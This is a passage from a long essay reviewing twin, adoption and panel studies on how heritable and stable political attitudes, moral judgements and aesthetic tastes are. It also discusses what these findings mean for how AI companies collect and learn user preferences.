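Twelve of the Virginia phrases had an identical or similar counterpart in an Australian twin survey. Heritability across the twelve averaged 32% in Virginia and 31% in Australia, but the estimates for some individual attitudes differed widely. Heritability was 35% in Virginia and 14% in Australia for socialism, and 32% and 7% for immigration. Alford and colleagues suggest that "socialism" was closer to a party label in Australia, which would fit the low heritability of party affiliation. The Australian survey also used the phrase "nonwhite immigration", which may have prompted a different reaction from "immigration" alone.

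In 2014, researchers pooled nine studies with more than 12,000 twin pairs and 19 measures of political ideology. The twins came from Australia, Hungary, Denmark, Sweden and the United States, as ScienceNordic reports, and the surveys covered four decades. Schwabe and colleagues report that, on weighted average, 40% of the variation in ideology was genetic, 18% came from shared environment and 42% from nonshared environment. The researchers found genetic influence with every measure except a question that used the phrase "Left–Right". They also searched the DNA of several samples for variants linked to ideology, but no variant reached statistical significance. Schwabe and colleagues think the mixture of questionnaires may partly explain this.

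The 40% is an average, and estimates from individual studies can be far from it. Schwabe and colleagues list a study of the Virginia twins and their relatives that estimated the heritability of conservatism at 65% for men and 45% for women. A study of Minnesota twins raised apart estimated it at 56%. Those twins grew up in different homes, so similar treatment by the same parents can't explain why they were alike. However, such pairs are uncommon.

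Adoption offers a more direct way to study parents' influence, because a child who shares her adoptive parents' politics didn't inherit those politics through their genes. In *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* (2021), researchers studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. They found that both parents influenced most of the seven attitudes measured, through both genes and the environment. Genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism, while the environment that parents provided mattered most for political orientation and egalitarianism.

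These results make it hard to argue that parents' influence wears off once their children grow up, although adoptive parents and their children could be similar for other reasons, such as grown children changing their parents' minds. Adoption studies also find genetic influence, which supports the twin findings because adoption studies don't assume that identical and fraternal twins have equally similar surroundings. They also suggest that the low shared-environment estimates in some twin studies understate parents' influence.

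### When genetic influence appears

Most of these estimates come from adult twins, and the results differ for children. Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time*, combined surveys that followed twins through childhood and adolescence with a single survey of adult twins. They found no genetic influence on political attitudes before adulthood, while the influence of the shared environment grew markedly between the ages of 9 and 17. Among twins in their early twenties who had left their parents' home, the genetic influence was sizeable, and it was about the same in older adults.

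Genes may begin to matter so late because young adults choose more of their surroundings, and identical twins with the same leanings tend to choose similar friends and news sources. A less likely explanation is that the family's influence fades while genetic differences stay the same, so those differences make up a larger share of the remaining variation. This could account for part of the rise in the genetic share, but not for how it rises from zero.

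If this is right, the heritability of adult attitudes partly measures the effects of surroundings that people chose, and it could change if the available choices change. Hatemi and colleagues' adult data also came from a single survey, so they compared 25-year-olds with different people aged 60 instead of following the same people for 35 years. The steady genetic influence they found through adult life is therefore not evidence that adults' attitudes stay the same.

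A newer German study didn't find this rise. Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, used data from 1,440 families, including 1,198 complete twin pairs, 435 other siblings and 2,016 parents. The twins fell into three groups that averaged 15, 21 and 27 years old. The researchers studied two broad orientations that help to predict prejudice and support for authoritarian politics:

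- **Right-wing authoritarianism** is a preference for collective security and established conventions over social change. One question asked whether obedience, discipline and virtue are the keys to a good life.
- **Social dominance orientation** is a preference for hierarchy between groups, with one's own group favoured. One question asked whether there would be fewer problems if some groups kept to themselves.

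Earlier twin studies had mostly put the genetic share of variance at 30% to 50% for authoritarianism and around 30% for social dominance. The shared environment accounted for 10% to 30% of the variance in authoritarianism and about 10% in social dominance. Kandler and colleagues found that the total genetic share was similar for the two, and that the main difference was the family's influence. Parents passed on authoritarianism partly through the home they provided, and an overlap between parents' genes and that home accounted for about 17% of the variance. Neither effect was noticeable for social dominance. After correction for measurement error, the nonshared environment accounted for 37% of the variance in social dominance but only 14% in authoritarianism.

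Kandler and colleagues predicted in advance that genetic variance would rise from one age group to the next and that the overlap between genes and home would shrink. Neither change was statistically significant. However, the influence of the environment that twins share with each other but not with their other siblings did grow. For authoritarianism, this influence was negligible at 15 and substantial among the adult twins. The researchers suggest that twins talk about politics more as they reach voting age, or that shared friends influence them both.

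This finding is relevant to the equal environments assumption because such conversations would inflate the genetic estimate if identical twins have them more often than fraternal twins do.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. They used different measures in different countries, and Kandler and colleagues cite another German study that found a larger genetic share of left–right orientation in young adults than in adolescents. Their own study had limited power to detect differences between age groups, and it measured each orientation with only four questions. The reliabilities, estimated from how consistent the answers were with each other, were just 0.59 and 0.50. They surveyed these attitudes only once, so the 27-year-olds might differ from the 15-year-olds because of when they grew up, not because they are older. Their results are a good reason not to assume that genetic influence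 always rises with age, but they don't refute the rise found for liberal and conservative attitudes in the earlier samples.

### The same twins, years apart

A second survey of the same twins lets researchers divide up stability itself. Suppose people's answers in one survey correlate at 0.70 with their own answers three years later. The researchers then compare one twin's earlier answer with the other twin's later answer. Suppose that correlation is 0.50 for identical twins and 0.30 for fraternal twins. The usual formulas then divide up the 0.70:

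Genes: 2 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.40

Shared environment: 2 × 0.30 − 0.50 = 0.10

Nonshared environment: 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20

In this example, genes account for 0.40 of the 0.70, or 57% of the stability. In a single survey, the nonshared part includes measurement error. But random errors in the first survey don't predict errors in the second, so they don't add to the correlation between the two. The nonshared 0.20 therefore reflects experiences that only one twin had and whose effects lasted at least three years.

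*Sources of Stability in Social and Economic Ideological Orientations* (Ksiazkiewicz, Klemmensen and colleagues, 2020) compared a Danish and an American panel of twins over three to four years. In both countries, genes and individual life experiences helped keep people's social ideology stable. The shared environment was important only among the Danes, who were younger. For economic ideology, genes contributed to stability only among the Americans. The role of genes in keeping views stable therefore seems to depend on the kind of view, the country and perhaps the generation.

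Rasmussen, Weinschenk and colleagues (2024) followed Danish twins in *Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes*. The twins were born between 1970 and 1989 and answered questions in 2009, 2012 and 2019 (Dolan 2024, *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology*). The social questions covered topics such as crime, homosexuality and national customs, and the economic questions covered taxes, income inequality and social reforms.

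Dolan gives the sample as 2,471 pairs, but the number almost certainly counts people. Rasmussen and colleagues describe a dataset of twins with N = 2,471 and don't mention pairs. In *Dynamics in the heritability of leadership role occupancy*, Florczak, Rasmussen and colleagues also followed Danish twins over three surveys and ten years, and they count 1,079 pairs, or 2,158 people. Both studies probably drew on the same panel. If so, 2,471 fits well as a count of individuals, including some whose twin didn't take part, whereas 2,471 pairs would be nearly 5,000 people. Twin models get their information from complete pairs, so half as many pairs means less power to detect small genetic effects.

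Rasmussen and colleagues used a growth model, which describes each person by a starting level and a rate of change. They could then test separately whether identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins in where they started and in how they changed. Suppose two identical twins, Karen and Lise, both scored 4 out of 10 for support for redistribution in 2009 and 6 in 2019. If identical twins changed together like this more than fraternal twins did, the researchers would attribute part of the change to genes.

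Genes and environment both helped explain the stability of social and economic ideology, but only the environment explained change. The environment that twins share explained changes in social ideology. For economic ideology, experiences that only one twin had also mattered, and Dolan gives the example of one twin losing a job.

This result concerns differences between people in how their views changed, so it leaves out any shift that all Danes made together and doesn't show how much their views changed in total.

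The shared environment may be something other than the family home. These twins were about 20 to 39 years old at the start and 30 to 49 at the end, so most had presumably moved out. They may still have lived in the same region, known the same people or persuaded each other. Twins are also the same age, so if people in their thirties changed their political preferences more than people in their forties, an analysis that didn't adjust for age would count that difference as shared environment.

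The finding for social ideology is also hard to believe if taken literally. If the shared environment were the only source of differences in change, both twins in every pair would have changed by exactly the same amount. Adults lead lives too separate for that. More likely, genes and individual experiences also contributed, but too little for the study to detect. Three surveys give only a rough estimate of one person's rate of change, so the study could easily miss a modest genetic effect.

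Genes could also affect how easily people change without affecting the direction. Alford and colleagues suggest that genes may make some people's attitudes more flexible than others'. Suppose Karen and Lise are both unusually open to persuasion. Karen marries a socialist and moves left, while Lise joins a firm of libertarians and moves right. Their genes helped both of them move, but in opposite directions, so the growth model would not attribute the changes to genes. The Danish result therefore counts against an inherited tendency to drift in a particular direction, but much less against inherited differences in how persuadable people are.

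The result also has to fit with the finding that genetic influence appears late. If genetic differences explain nothing about people's politics at 17 and a good deal at 25, they must have influenced some of the changes in between. The Danish twins were mostly past that age in 2009, so both findings can be true. Genes may contribute to political differences as people become independent, and then help keep their views stable while their surroundings account for later changes.

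The two Danish analyses disagree about whether genes contribute to the stability of economic ideology. Ksiazkiewicz and colleagues found no genetic contribution over a few years, while Rasmussen and colleagues found one over ten. The studies share several researchers and may share many of their twins. The longer period and the different statistical model could both explain the discrepancy, but it suggests that conclusions about economic ideology are still fragile. Rasmussen and colleagues also note that Danish twins are fairly alike in ethnicity and culture, and ask whether the pattern would hold elsewhere.

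Even so, these panels are the most direct evidence on whether heritable political preferences last. Inherited differences help explain why people who start further left tend to stay further left, but the panels provide no evidence that genes fix anyone's views or predict where those views will go next. A system that knew a Danish user's inherited leanings in 2009 would have had some idea of where she stood, but those leanings would have helped it little in predicting how she would change.

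### People who know little about politics

All of these estimates rest on the assumption that people's survey answers are views they hold, which is less safe for people who have barely thought about the issue. In *Genes, Ideology, and Sophistication* (2021), Kalmoe and Johnson reported the Minnesota estimates mentioned earlier, with a heritability of 74% among the best-informed fifth and 29% in the less-informed half. They found a similar pattern for single issues, for how well people's opinions fit together, and for whether people called themselves liberal or conservative. They conclude that political knowledge helps people express their genetic predispositions as political opinions.

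A simpler explanation is that poorly informed people give noisier answers, which lowers heritability. But for noise to produce the whole gap, the less-informed half's answers would have to be only about 39% as reliable as those of the best informed (0.29 / 0.74 = 0.39). Schwabe and colleagues cite reliabilities between 0.74 and 0.94 for versions of the same conservatism questionnaire in general samples. Reliability may well be lower among people who know little about politics, but it would have to be far lower to explain the whole gap. Noise probably explains part of the gap, and a weaker link between dispositions and opinions explains the rest.

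Comparing well-informed and poorly informed people also doesn't show what would happen if someone became better informed, because the two groups differ in other ways, some of them genetic. *Genetic basis of political sophistication* (2012) reports that additive genetic effects account for between 48% and 76% of the variation in education, political interest and political knowledge. Perhaps people who enjoy politics develop views that suit their temperament, and would have done so even with fewer facts. PsyPost's *New research indicates political knowledge facilitates the expression of innate ideological predispositions* reports that the survey data are public, so others can test this idea. They would have to rebuild the main analysis, because Johnson died while the article was under revision and Kalmoe could not find the files for it.

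A recorded answer can be weak evidence of a settled preference. Schwabe and colleagues point out that a "?" on the Virginia questionnaire could mean that the person didn't know what "busing" referred to, hadn't decided, didn't care, or preferred not to say. Researchers usually scored all of these as halfway between yes and no. The typical twin gave a definite answer to 21 of the 28 phrases, and Alford and colleagues found that the tendency to give one was 36% heritable, with almost no effect of the shared environment. A definite answer may therefore partly reflect how inclined a person is to offer opinions.

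People who compare chatbot answers to train a reward model face a similar problem. Someone who has never thought about rent control may have to choose between two answers about it. If many such people pick at random, the model will learn the same thing as it would from people who understood both answers and found them equally good. Companies can reduce this confusion by letting people say that they don't know, asking separately whether they understood the issue, and repeating some questions later to see whether people give the same answers. Explaining the issue first would also help, but the explanation may shape the opinion the company records.

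The lower heritability among less-informed people is no reason to give their preferences less weight. A tenant may have no opinion on rent control as a policy and still care a lot about her rent.

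## Moral preferences in twin studies

Twin researchers' estimates of the heritability of moral preferences range from almost zero to more than 80%. Much of the disagreement arises because their questionnaires asked very different questions.

### Four ways to ask about right and wrong

Moral foundations theory holds that people judge right and wrong through at least five innate intuitions: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (purity of body and mind). In one format of its questionnaires, people say how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is wrong, such as whether someone was harmed. In the other, they say whether they agree with a statement, such as that all children need to learn respect for authority. Researchers often group care and fairness as "individualising" foundations, which protect individuals, and the other three as "binding" foundations, which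 hold groups together.

In a sacrificial dilemma, respondents judge a specific case, such as whether it is right to push a stranger into the path of a runaway tram to stop it from killing five people.

People who would push are often called utilitarian, after the view that the right act is the one that maximises overall well-being. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale divides this outlook into two parts. Impartial beneficence is equal concern for everyone's welfare, and an example item is that a person must sacrifice a leg if nothing else will save a stranger's life in an emergency. Instrumental harm is willingness to hurt some people for a greater good, as in the item that harming an innocent person is right if it is necessary to help several others.

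The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's value survey asks people how important goals such as "equality" (equal opportunity for all) are as guiding principles in their lives. It does not ask about particular acts. The answers place people on two dimensions, one between concern for others and self-interest and the other between openness to change and conservation.

### The dispute over moral foundations

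In *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (2016), Smith, Alford and colleagues tested three predictions of moral foundations theory. If the foundations are innate and political views develop from them, a person's foundation scores should be fairly stable, changes in those scores should predict changes in the person's politics, and genes should explain some of the differences in scores between people. The researchers surveyed Australian twins around 2008 and again about two years later. They found that the scores changed substantially, that these shifts explained little about changes in political attitudes, and that there was little evidence the scores were heritable.

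The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who helped to develop the theory, replied in *Are moral foundations heritable?* that the first round had barely measured moral foundations. The researchers had improvised a ten-question version, with two questions per foundation, and used an established 20-question version only in the second round. Haidt tested the same ten questions on old data from 28,596 people. Reliability, meaning how well a person's answers about the same foundation agreed, averaged 0.74 with six questions per foundation, 0.71 with four and 0.53 with the two the twins answered. The average correlation with political ideology fell from 0.45 with six questions to 0.40 with four and 0.29 with two.

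With reliabilities of 0.53 and 0.71, the twins' scores in the two rounds would correlate at only about 0.61 (the square root of 0.53 × 0.71) even if nobody had changed. A moral foundation with a true heritability of 40% would appear about 21% heritable in the first round and 28% in the second. The study measured ideology with 23 questions, which makes the score more reliable, so ideology would look steadier and more heritable even if it were not. Haidt compares this to judging one mountain by a child's drawings and another by photographs, then concluding that the first mountain had moved.

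Smith and colleagues had tried to show that their two-question scores were good enough by comparing them with four-question scores for the same foundation in a larger dataset. The correlations were between 0.73 and 0.88. But the four questions included the same two, so the scores were bound to correlate. Haidt compared the average of two columns of random digits with the average of four columns that included those two, and got a correlation of 0.74.

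Part of Haidt's reply is weaker. He argues that the first-round format made the short scores look more reliable than they were, because some people rate nearly every consideration as highly relevant, so their answers agree whichever foundation they concern. But if that habit lasts, it should also have made the twins' scores look more stable over two years, and Haidt himself calls the retest figures dismal. Agreement between answers is also an imperfect guide to reliability, because someone may care a lot about loyalty to family and not at all about loyalty to country, and give the same two conflicting answers every year.

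Haidt also rejects the test that links changes in morals to changes in politics. He argues that a woman may come to value authority more after having children and still call herself a liberal, because political identity is "socially sticky". That is plausible, but the more people's moral foundations can change without their politics changing, the less those foundations explain about politics.

The second round provides better evidence on heritability than the first. In a later paper, *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* (2020), Smith and Hatemi reanalysed the answers in a way designed to inflate the genetic share. They ignored the five separate foundations and differences between the sexes, and dropped every question on which fraternal twins were at least as alike as identical twins. Even so, heritability reached only 12% to 14% with ten questions and 23% to 24% with 20, and models with no genetic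 influence fitted just as well.

The longer questionnaire gave a higher figure, as we would expect if Haidt's objection were right. That figure is still low for questions picked to favour finding a genetic influence, although pooling different foundations may have hidden some of that influence. The panel therefore gives some reason to doubt that genes strongly affect people's answers to this questionnaire, but almost no information about whether moral foundations last.

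### Correcting for the noise

According to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Study shakes foundation of morals' role in political ideology*, the journal replicated the results. Such a check can catch mistakes in the analysis, but it can't make up for a weak questionnaire. Smith said that if someone found the foundations to be "super-heritable", he would want to see what they had done differently.

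Zakharin and Bates (2022) did find substantial heritability, in two twin studies with 2,020 participants in total. They used latent variables, which capture what several answers have in common. If Jane gives high ratings to obedience, loyalty and purity, they attribute the common part to an underlying "binding" concern. Random error in her answer about obedience doesn't affect her answer about purity, so it isn't part of what the answers share. The individualising concern was 49% heritable and the binding concern 66%.

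These percentages are the heritability of the common part, not of the answers themselves. If the binding concern accounted for half of the variance in people's loyalty scores, its 66% heritability would add only 33 percentage points to the heritability of those scores. Much of the gap between Zakharin and Bates's results and the Australian ones could therefore come from differences in measurement.

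Zakharin and Bates also needed a third latent variable, a general tendency to rate everything as morally important, which was 40% heritable. This could reflect moral seriousness or the habit of giving high ratings that Haidt describes. Such a habit could well run in families, since even the tendency to give definite answers was 36% heritable in the Virginia twin survey. A preprint twin study tested a rival theory, which divides morality into seven kinds of cooperation, such as helping family and respecting property. According to Health & Medicine Week's *Modular Morals* (2024), the study found several heritable moral mechanisms and also needed a general one, but in contrast to Zakharin and Bates's result, the general one was not significantly heritable, and it may reflect response bias.

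It is less clear whether each foundation has genetic influences of its own. Zakharin and Bates's abstract reports such influences for three of the five (care, fairness and sanctity), but their discussion describes three of the five as non-significant. They note that both datasets used abbreviated questionnaires, which may not have separated the foundations. In an earlier paper, *Remapping the foundations of morality* (2021), they found that existing models of the questionnaire's structure fit people's answers poorly, and they proposed a model with seven foundations instead. If the questionnaire doesn't measure five distinct foundations, a separate heritability estimate for each one doesn't mean very much.

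A German project also used latent variables and reached a different result for the binding foundations. Kandler, Penner and colleagues (2019) summarise it in *The Study of Personality Architecture and Dynamics (SPeADy)*.

| | Genetic | Shared environment | Nonshared environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 73% | little or none | 27% |
| Fairness | 51% | little or none | 48% |
| Loyalty | little or none | 31% | 69% |
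| Authority | little or none | 36% | 60% |
| Sanctity | 28% | 38% | 34% |

Both the German results and those of Zakharin and Bates suggest that genes account for about half or more of the differences between people in care and fairness, once researchers correct for random error. The two teams' results conflict on the binding foundations, and random error can't explain this because both teams corrected for it. One team found a binding concern that was mostly genetic, while the other found that twins' shared environment mattered for loyalty and authority and their genes hardly did.

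Sample size may partly explain the difference in results. The whole German project had 221 identical and 349 fraternal pairs, too few to separate genes from shared environment precisely. The twins were between 14 and 88 years old, so unless the analysis adjusted for age, differences between generations could have inflated the estimated effect of shared environment, as they could in the Danish panel. Heritability may also really differ between the countries, since it depends on the population.

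### Dilemmas and utilitarian judgement

Smith and Hatemi's 2020 paper included a reanalysis of moral foundations, but they mainly wanted to know whether a different instrument would give a different answer. They looked at twins' responses to moral dilemmas and found what the abstract calls "consistent and significant evidence of heritability". Both had worked on the study that found little heritability in moral foundations, so it is hard to argue that they always favour genetic explanations.

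Still, judgments about runaway tram dilemmas cover only a small part of morality. Smith and Hatemi cite research that found little relationship between people's willingness to sacrifice someone in a hypothetical case and their other utilitarian beliefs. One person may approve of pushing a stranger in front of the tram because five lives matter more than one, and another because hurting a stranger doesn't bother him much.

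The Oxford scale can distinguish between those two people. Timothy Bates, Zakharin's co-author, gave it to twins in the Brisbane Adolescent Twin Study, as Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*. Heritability was 58% for impartial beneficence, 42% for instrumental harm and 52% for the overall score, and the shared environment had minimal influence. The genetic influences on the two parts of the scale were largely independent, so someone who inherits a leaning towards helping strangers is not especially likely to inherit one towards harming a few people to help many.

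The difference between 58% and 42% is probably too small to take seriously. Kara-Yakoubian reports a sample of 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins. If those are individuals rather than pairs, there were at most 219 complete identical pairs and 313 fraternal ones. With that many pairs, chance alone could shift a 50% estimate from the simple twin formula by almost 30 percentage points in either direction. Models that leave out the shared environment give more precise estimates, but only if its influence is negligible.

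Kara-Yakoubian writes that these leanings might be "partially written in our DNA", but twin correlations can't establish the permanence that phrase suggests. A teenager's concern for strangers could fade by the time she is 30, even if such concern is 58% heritable. There is less evidence on how long moral judgements last than on heritability. Rehren (2020) compared the stability of responses to dilemmas and two moral questionnaires in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, noting that stability is often seen as a signature feature of moral judgement but that little research had focused on testing it.

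### Basic values

Researchers have studied Schwartz's values in more twin samples. *Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published studies. Identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins for most values in most studies. The shared environment generally mattered less than genes, which counts against theories that children learn their values at home. The nonshared environment contributed to every value.

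The statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. This range is probably too high because it excludes non-significant estimates. In a small study, only large estimates can reach significance, so a true heritability of 30% will appear either as a non-significant result or as an overestimate. Kandler and colleagues' estimate of 40% to 50% for the two main dimensions is more believable.

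The Dutch panel described earlier provides better evidence that values last. People's rank order on the importance they gave to various values had a twelve-year stability of roughly 0.80 after correction for noise. The survey didn't include twins, so it can't show whether genes were the reason for this stability.

### How the questions shape what a system learns

In the German project, people who put others' welfare above their own success on the value questionnaire also tended to score higher on care and fairness, but the correlation was only 0.28. Kandler and colleagues attribute it entirely to the environment. Genes help explain differences on both measures, but apparently not the same genes, so the inherited part of someone's concern for others would depend on which measure a researcher used.

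Authority raises a similar problem. Genes had little or no influence on the authority foundation in that project, but most earlier twin studies of right-wing authoritarianism, which also covers obedience and respect for convention, found that genes explained 30% to 50% of the variation. Few users would notice much difference between questions about the two, but an AI company would be recording a preference that looks learned if it asked about the first and partly inherited if it asked about the second.

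Combining questions can be just as misleading. Suppose Jack scores 6 out of 7 for impartial beneficence and 2 for instrumental harm, and Jane scores 2 and 6. Both average 4, so a system that learned only their overall utilitarian score would treat them alike. Jack might want an assistant to suggest giving away a tenth of his salary, and Jane would find that absurd. If the system learned from tram dilemmas instead, it could distinguish their views on instrumental harm but would learn nothing about their views on giving.

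Short questionnaires make preferences look less stable than they are. If a company asks each user only two questions about fairness every January, the scores will vary a good deal from year to year even if nobody's views change. A system that treated this variation as real change would give less weight to older answers, which it needs to average out the noise.

The format of the questions matters too. Haidt and the other designers of the moral foundations questionnaire suspected that ratings of relevance capture people's theories about their own morality, while reactions to specific statements come closer to the judgements they actually make. AI companies face the same choice between asking users to state their principles and having them compare answers about particular cases. A user might say that loyalty has nothing to do with right and wrong, then consistently prefer answers that criticise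 a man for reporting his brother to the tax office. A company that keeps only one of these records has chosen which preference the system will serve, whereas keeping both at least lets the assistant point out the conflict and ask the user about it.

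## Aesthetic preferences, twins and repeated exposure

Tastes are easier to ask about than politics or morals, because a researcher can show people a photograph and ask how much they like it, even if they have never thought about the subject before. But one set of ratings contains several different preferences, and a genetic estimate for one may not apply to the others.

### Three measures from one set of ratings

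A taste study can measure at least three things:

- **General liking**: how high a person's ratings are on average.
- **Typicality**: how closely her ratings rise and fall with the average person's.
- **Individual pattern**: which pictures she likes more, or less, than other people do.

In this invented example, two pairs of twins rate four photographs from 1 to 7. The last column gives the correlation between each person's ratings and the group's.

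| | Lake | Bridge | Alley | Car park | Average rating | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole group | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | |
| Ida | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Eva, Ida's twin | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Jan | 6 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Kai, Jan's twin | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.8 |

Ida and Eva have the same general liking and the same typicality, yet they disagree about every photograph, and their ratings correlate at −0.8. Jan and Kai rank the photographs in the same order and share an unusual fondness for the bridge and the car park, but Jan rates everything two points higher.

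If identical twins were usually like Ida and Eva, and fraternal twins had less similar scores, general liking and typicality would both be heritable, even though genes wouldn't make twins like the same photographs. If identical twins were usually like Jan and Kai, the individual pattern could be highly heritable while general liking was not. People with the same pattern always have the same typicality, but people with the same typicality can have different patterns. This matters for the best-known twin study of taste.

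### Attractive faces

In 2015, Laura Germine, Jeremy Wilmer and colleagues asked 547 pairs of identical twins and 214 pairs of same-sex fraternal twins to rate the attractiveness of 200 faces. According to Wellesley College's *New Study Shows Opinions About Beauty Are Shaped By Past Experiences* (2015), they had first tested more than 35,000 volunteers online. Two people chosen at random shared only about half of their preferences. Medical News Today puts the agreement at 48% even after an adjustment for inconsistency in each person's own ratings, so careless rating doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

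Genes explained about 22% of the differences in individual face preferences, and the nonshared environment explained the other 78%. Wilmer was surprised that families seemed to matter so little. The researchers did not identify the experiences responsible, but they suggested friendships, the media and a first boyfriend or girlfriend. The study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder*, contrasts these preferences with the ability to recognise faces, which varies mainly because of genes.

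In *Individual differences in trust evaluations are shaped mostly by environments, not genes*, Sutherland, Burton and colleagues (2020) found something similar for judgments of how trustworthy faces look. People differed consistently in whom they trusted, and personal experience explained most of these differences. The study's 1,264 twins also rated attractiveness and dominance (University of Western Australia, *Study shows how our experiences shape who we trust*, 2020).

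Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, reanalysed the data from both projects and questioned what the face scores measured. Germine and colleagues had scored each person by comparing her ratings with other people's average ratings, which very nearly measures typicality. Ida and Eva would have received the same score, so the 22% mostly reflects how conventional someone's taste in faces is rather than which faces she likes.

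The estimate also depends on what researchers adjust for. Using the same data, Bignardi and colleagues got a genetic estimate of 33% for the typicality of face preferences. Unlike Germine and colleagues, they did not adjust for people's ratings of other kinds of images. People with typical taste in faces tend to have typical taste in scenes too, and genes account for about two thirds of that overlap, so removing it would lower the genetic estimate for faces. Bignardi and colleagues also excluded people who rated inconsistently, which could raise their estimate.

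### Faces, scenes and abstract images

The twins in the 2015 project also rated 50 scenes and 50 abstract images, such as fractals, satellite photographs and kaleidoscope patterns. Bignardi and colleagues used all three sets to estimate the genetic share of typicality and of general liking, which they call evaluation-bias.

| | Variation in ratings due to differences between raters | Genetic share of general liking | Genetic share of typicality |
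|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images | 69% | 32% | none found |
| Scenes | 35% | 26% | 36% |
| Faces | 44% | 41% | 33% |

Genes and the nonshared environment, which includes measurement error, accounted for all the variation in every measure except the typicality of taste in abstract images, where the shared environment explained 29% and the nonshared environment 71%. In the second sample, which had rated only scenes and faces, all four genetic estimates were between 30% and 32%. These estimates barely changed when the researchers adjusted for the same people's answers to a non-aesthetic question about the faces, so a habit of giving high ratings doesn't explain the results.

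The finding of no genetic influence on taste for abstract images is uncertain. When the model allowed for both genes and shared environment, the 95% confidence interval for the genetic share ran from −31% to 37%, so the data are compatible with a share as large as the one for scenes. Bignardi and colleagues suggest that genes may constrain taste for natural things more than taste for artificial ones, but they note that their "scenes" included classrooms and construction sites. Older twin studies of paintings and drawings don't settle the question either. One estimated the heritability of aesthetic judgement at 67% and another at 0%, and both had very small samples.

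Bignardi and colleagues tested whether twins like the same pictures by correlating the ratings of the two people in each pair. Across the three kinds of image, the correlation averaged 0.64 for identical twins, 0.60 for fraternal twins and 0.54 for unrelated people of the same sex and similar age. Genes therefore seem to have a small effect on which pictures people like. For faces, the difference between identical and fraternal twins was statistically significant in the second sample but not in the first.

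These correlations include tastes that nearly everyone shares. The correlation between unrelated people is 0.54, which leaves 0.46 for individual patterns and random error. Identical twins share 0.10 of that 0.46, or about 22%, and fraternal twins share 0.06, or about 13%. The usual twin formulas then give a genetic share of about 17%, a shared-environment share of 4% and a nonshared share of 78%. These estimates are rough because they come from rounded averages and contain error. They suggest that genes influence the individual pattern less than they influence general liking, and that growing up in the same home has very little effect on it.

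### Enjoying music

Twin research on music mostly concerns how much people enjoy it, which is closer to general liking than to a preference for Bach over techno. In *Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment*, Bignardi, Wesseldijk and colleagues (2025) asked 9,169 Swedish twins aged 37 to 64 about five sources of pleasure in music, including the emotions it evokes, the urge to move to it and the bonds it creates with other people. Total scores on the questionnaire correlated at 0.55 for identical twins and 0.24 for fraternal twins. Heritability was 54%, with no sign of a shared-environment effect.

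About 70% of the genetic influence on music enjoyment was separate from how well people perceive music and how much they enjoy rewards in general, both of which the researchers measured. The genetic influences on the five sources of musical pleasure overlapped only in part, so someone might inherit a leaning towards dancing without a comparable leaning towards seeking out new songs.

People's reasons for listening to music are heritable to a similar degree. In *Dimensions of music use motivations*, Hansen, Røysamb and colleagues (2025) asked 2,611 Norwegian twins how much they used music to manage their emotions, bond with others, express who they are or have transcendent experiences. Heritability ranged from 38% to 52%. The shared environment may have mattered for social bonding, but the sample had only 190 complete fraternal pairs, too few to be sure.

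DNA evidence gives lower figures, as it does for politics. In *Genetic underpinnings of chills from art and music*, Bignardi, Admiraal and colleagues (2026) studied 15,606 Dutch people who reported whether they got chills from art, poetry or a melody. Resemblance between relatives accounted for 24% of the variation in chills from art and poetry and 29% for music. Common DNA differences accounted for only 6% and 7%, another case of missing heritability. Earlier twin studies had estimated 36% to 43% for art and poetry. Each score in the Dutch study came from a single question, so noise probably lowered its figures.

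### Lasting tastes from personal experience

A large share of variance from nonshared environment means that something made twins differ, but their tastes may still be stable. Suppose a woman spends a year in Lisbon at 19 and comes home loving fado, which her identical twin never hears. If she still loves it at 60, a twin study at either age would attribute the twins' difference to nonshared environment, even though her answers would be much the same both times.

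This lasting part can be large, as the music questionnaire shows. In an earlier sample, people's scores correlated at 0.94 with their own scores a year later, so random error and changes of rank within a year can explain only about 6% of the variation. If the Swedish twins answered as consistently, at least 40 of the 46 percentage points that genes did not explain would come from differences between twins that last a year or more.

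The evidence for pictures covers a much shorter time. The twins rated some images twice in the same test, and Bignardi and colleagues excluded anyone whose two sets of ratings correlated below 0.5, so the remaining twins had consistent tastes over a single sitting. The researchers suspect that general liking and typicality are lasting traits, while agreement about particular images depends more on passing states. In a separate sample, they found preliminary evidence that such agreement is less repeatable over longer periods than typicality is. If they are right, the individual pattern that a recommender system tries to learn is the least stable of the three.

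### Liking what is familiar

Tastes could also change through the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like a thing more after repeated encounters, without any reward or new information. Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, noted that the order in which students liked seven vegetables almost exactly matched the order of American farm production. But farmers might grow more lettuce because people like it, so he tested the effect with experiments.

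Zajonc showed 72 people a set of invented "Turkish" words, each up to 25 times, and had them say each word aloud. He then told them the words were adjectives and asked them to guess whether each meant something good or bad. The words shown most often varied from person to person, so the pleasant sound of some words could not alone explain the result. All 12 words received better ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them no more than twice. The same was true for 11 of 12 Chinese-looking characters, which people viewed in silence.

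These people were guessing at meanings, which isn't quite the same as saying what they liked. Their ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 10 viewings to 20 added about as much as going from one to two. By the same rule, a few more viewings would barely change someone's opinion of something they had already seen a thousand times.

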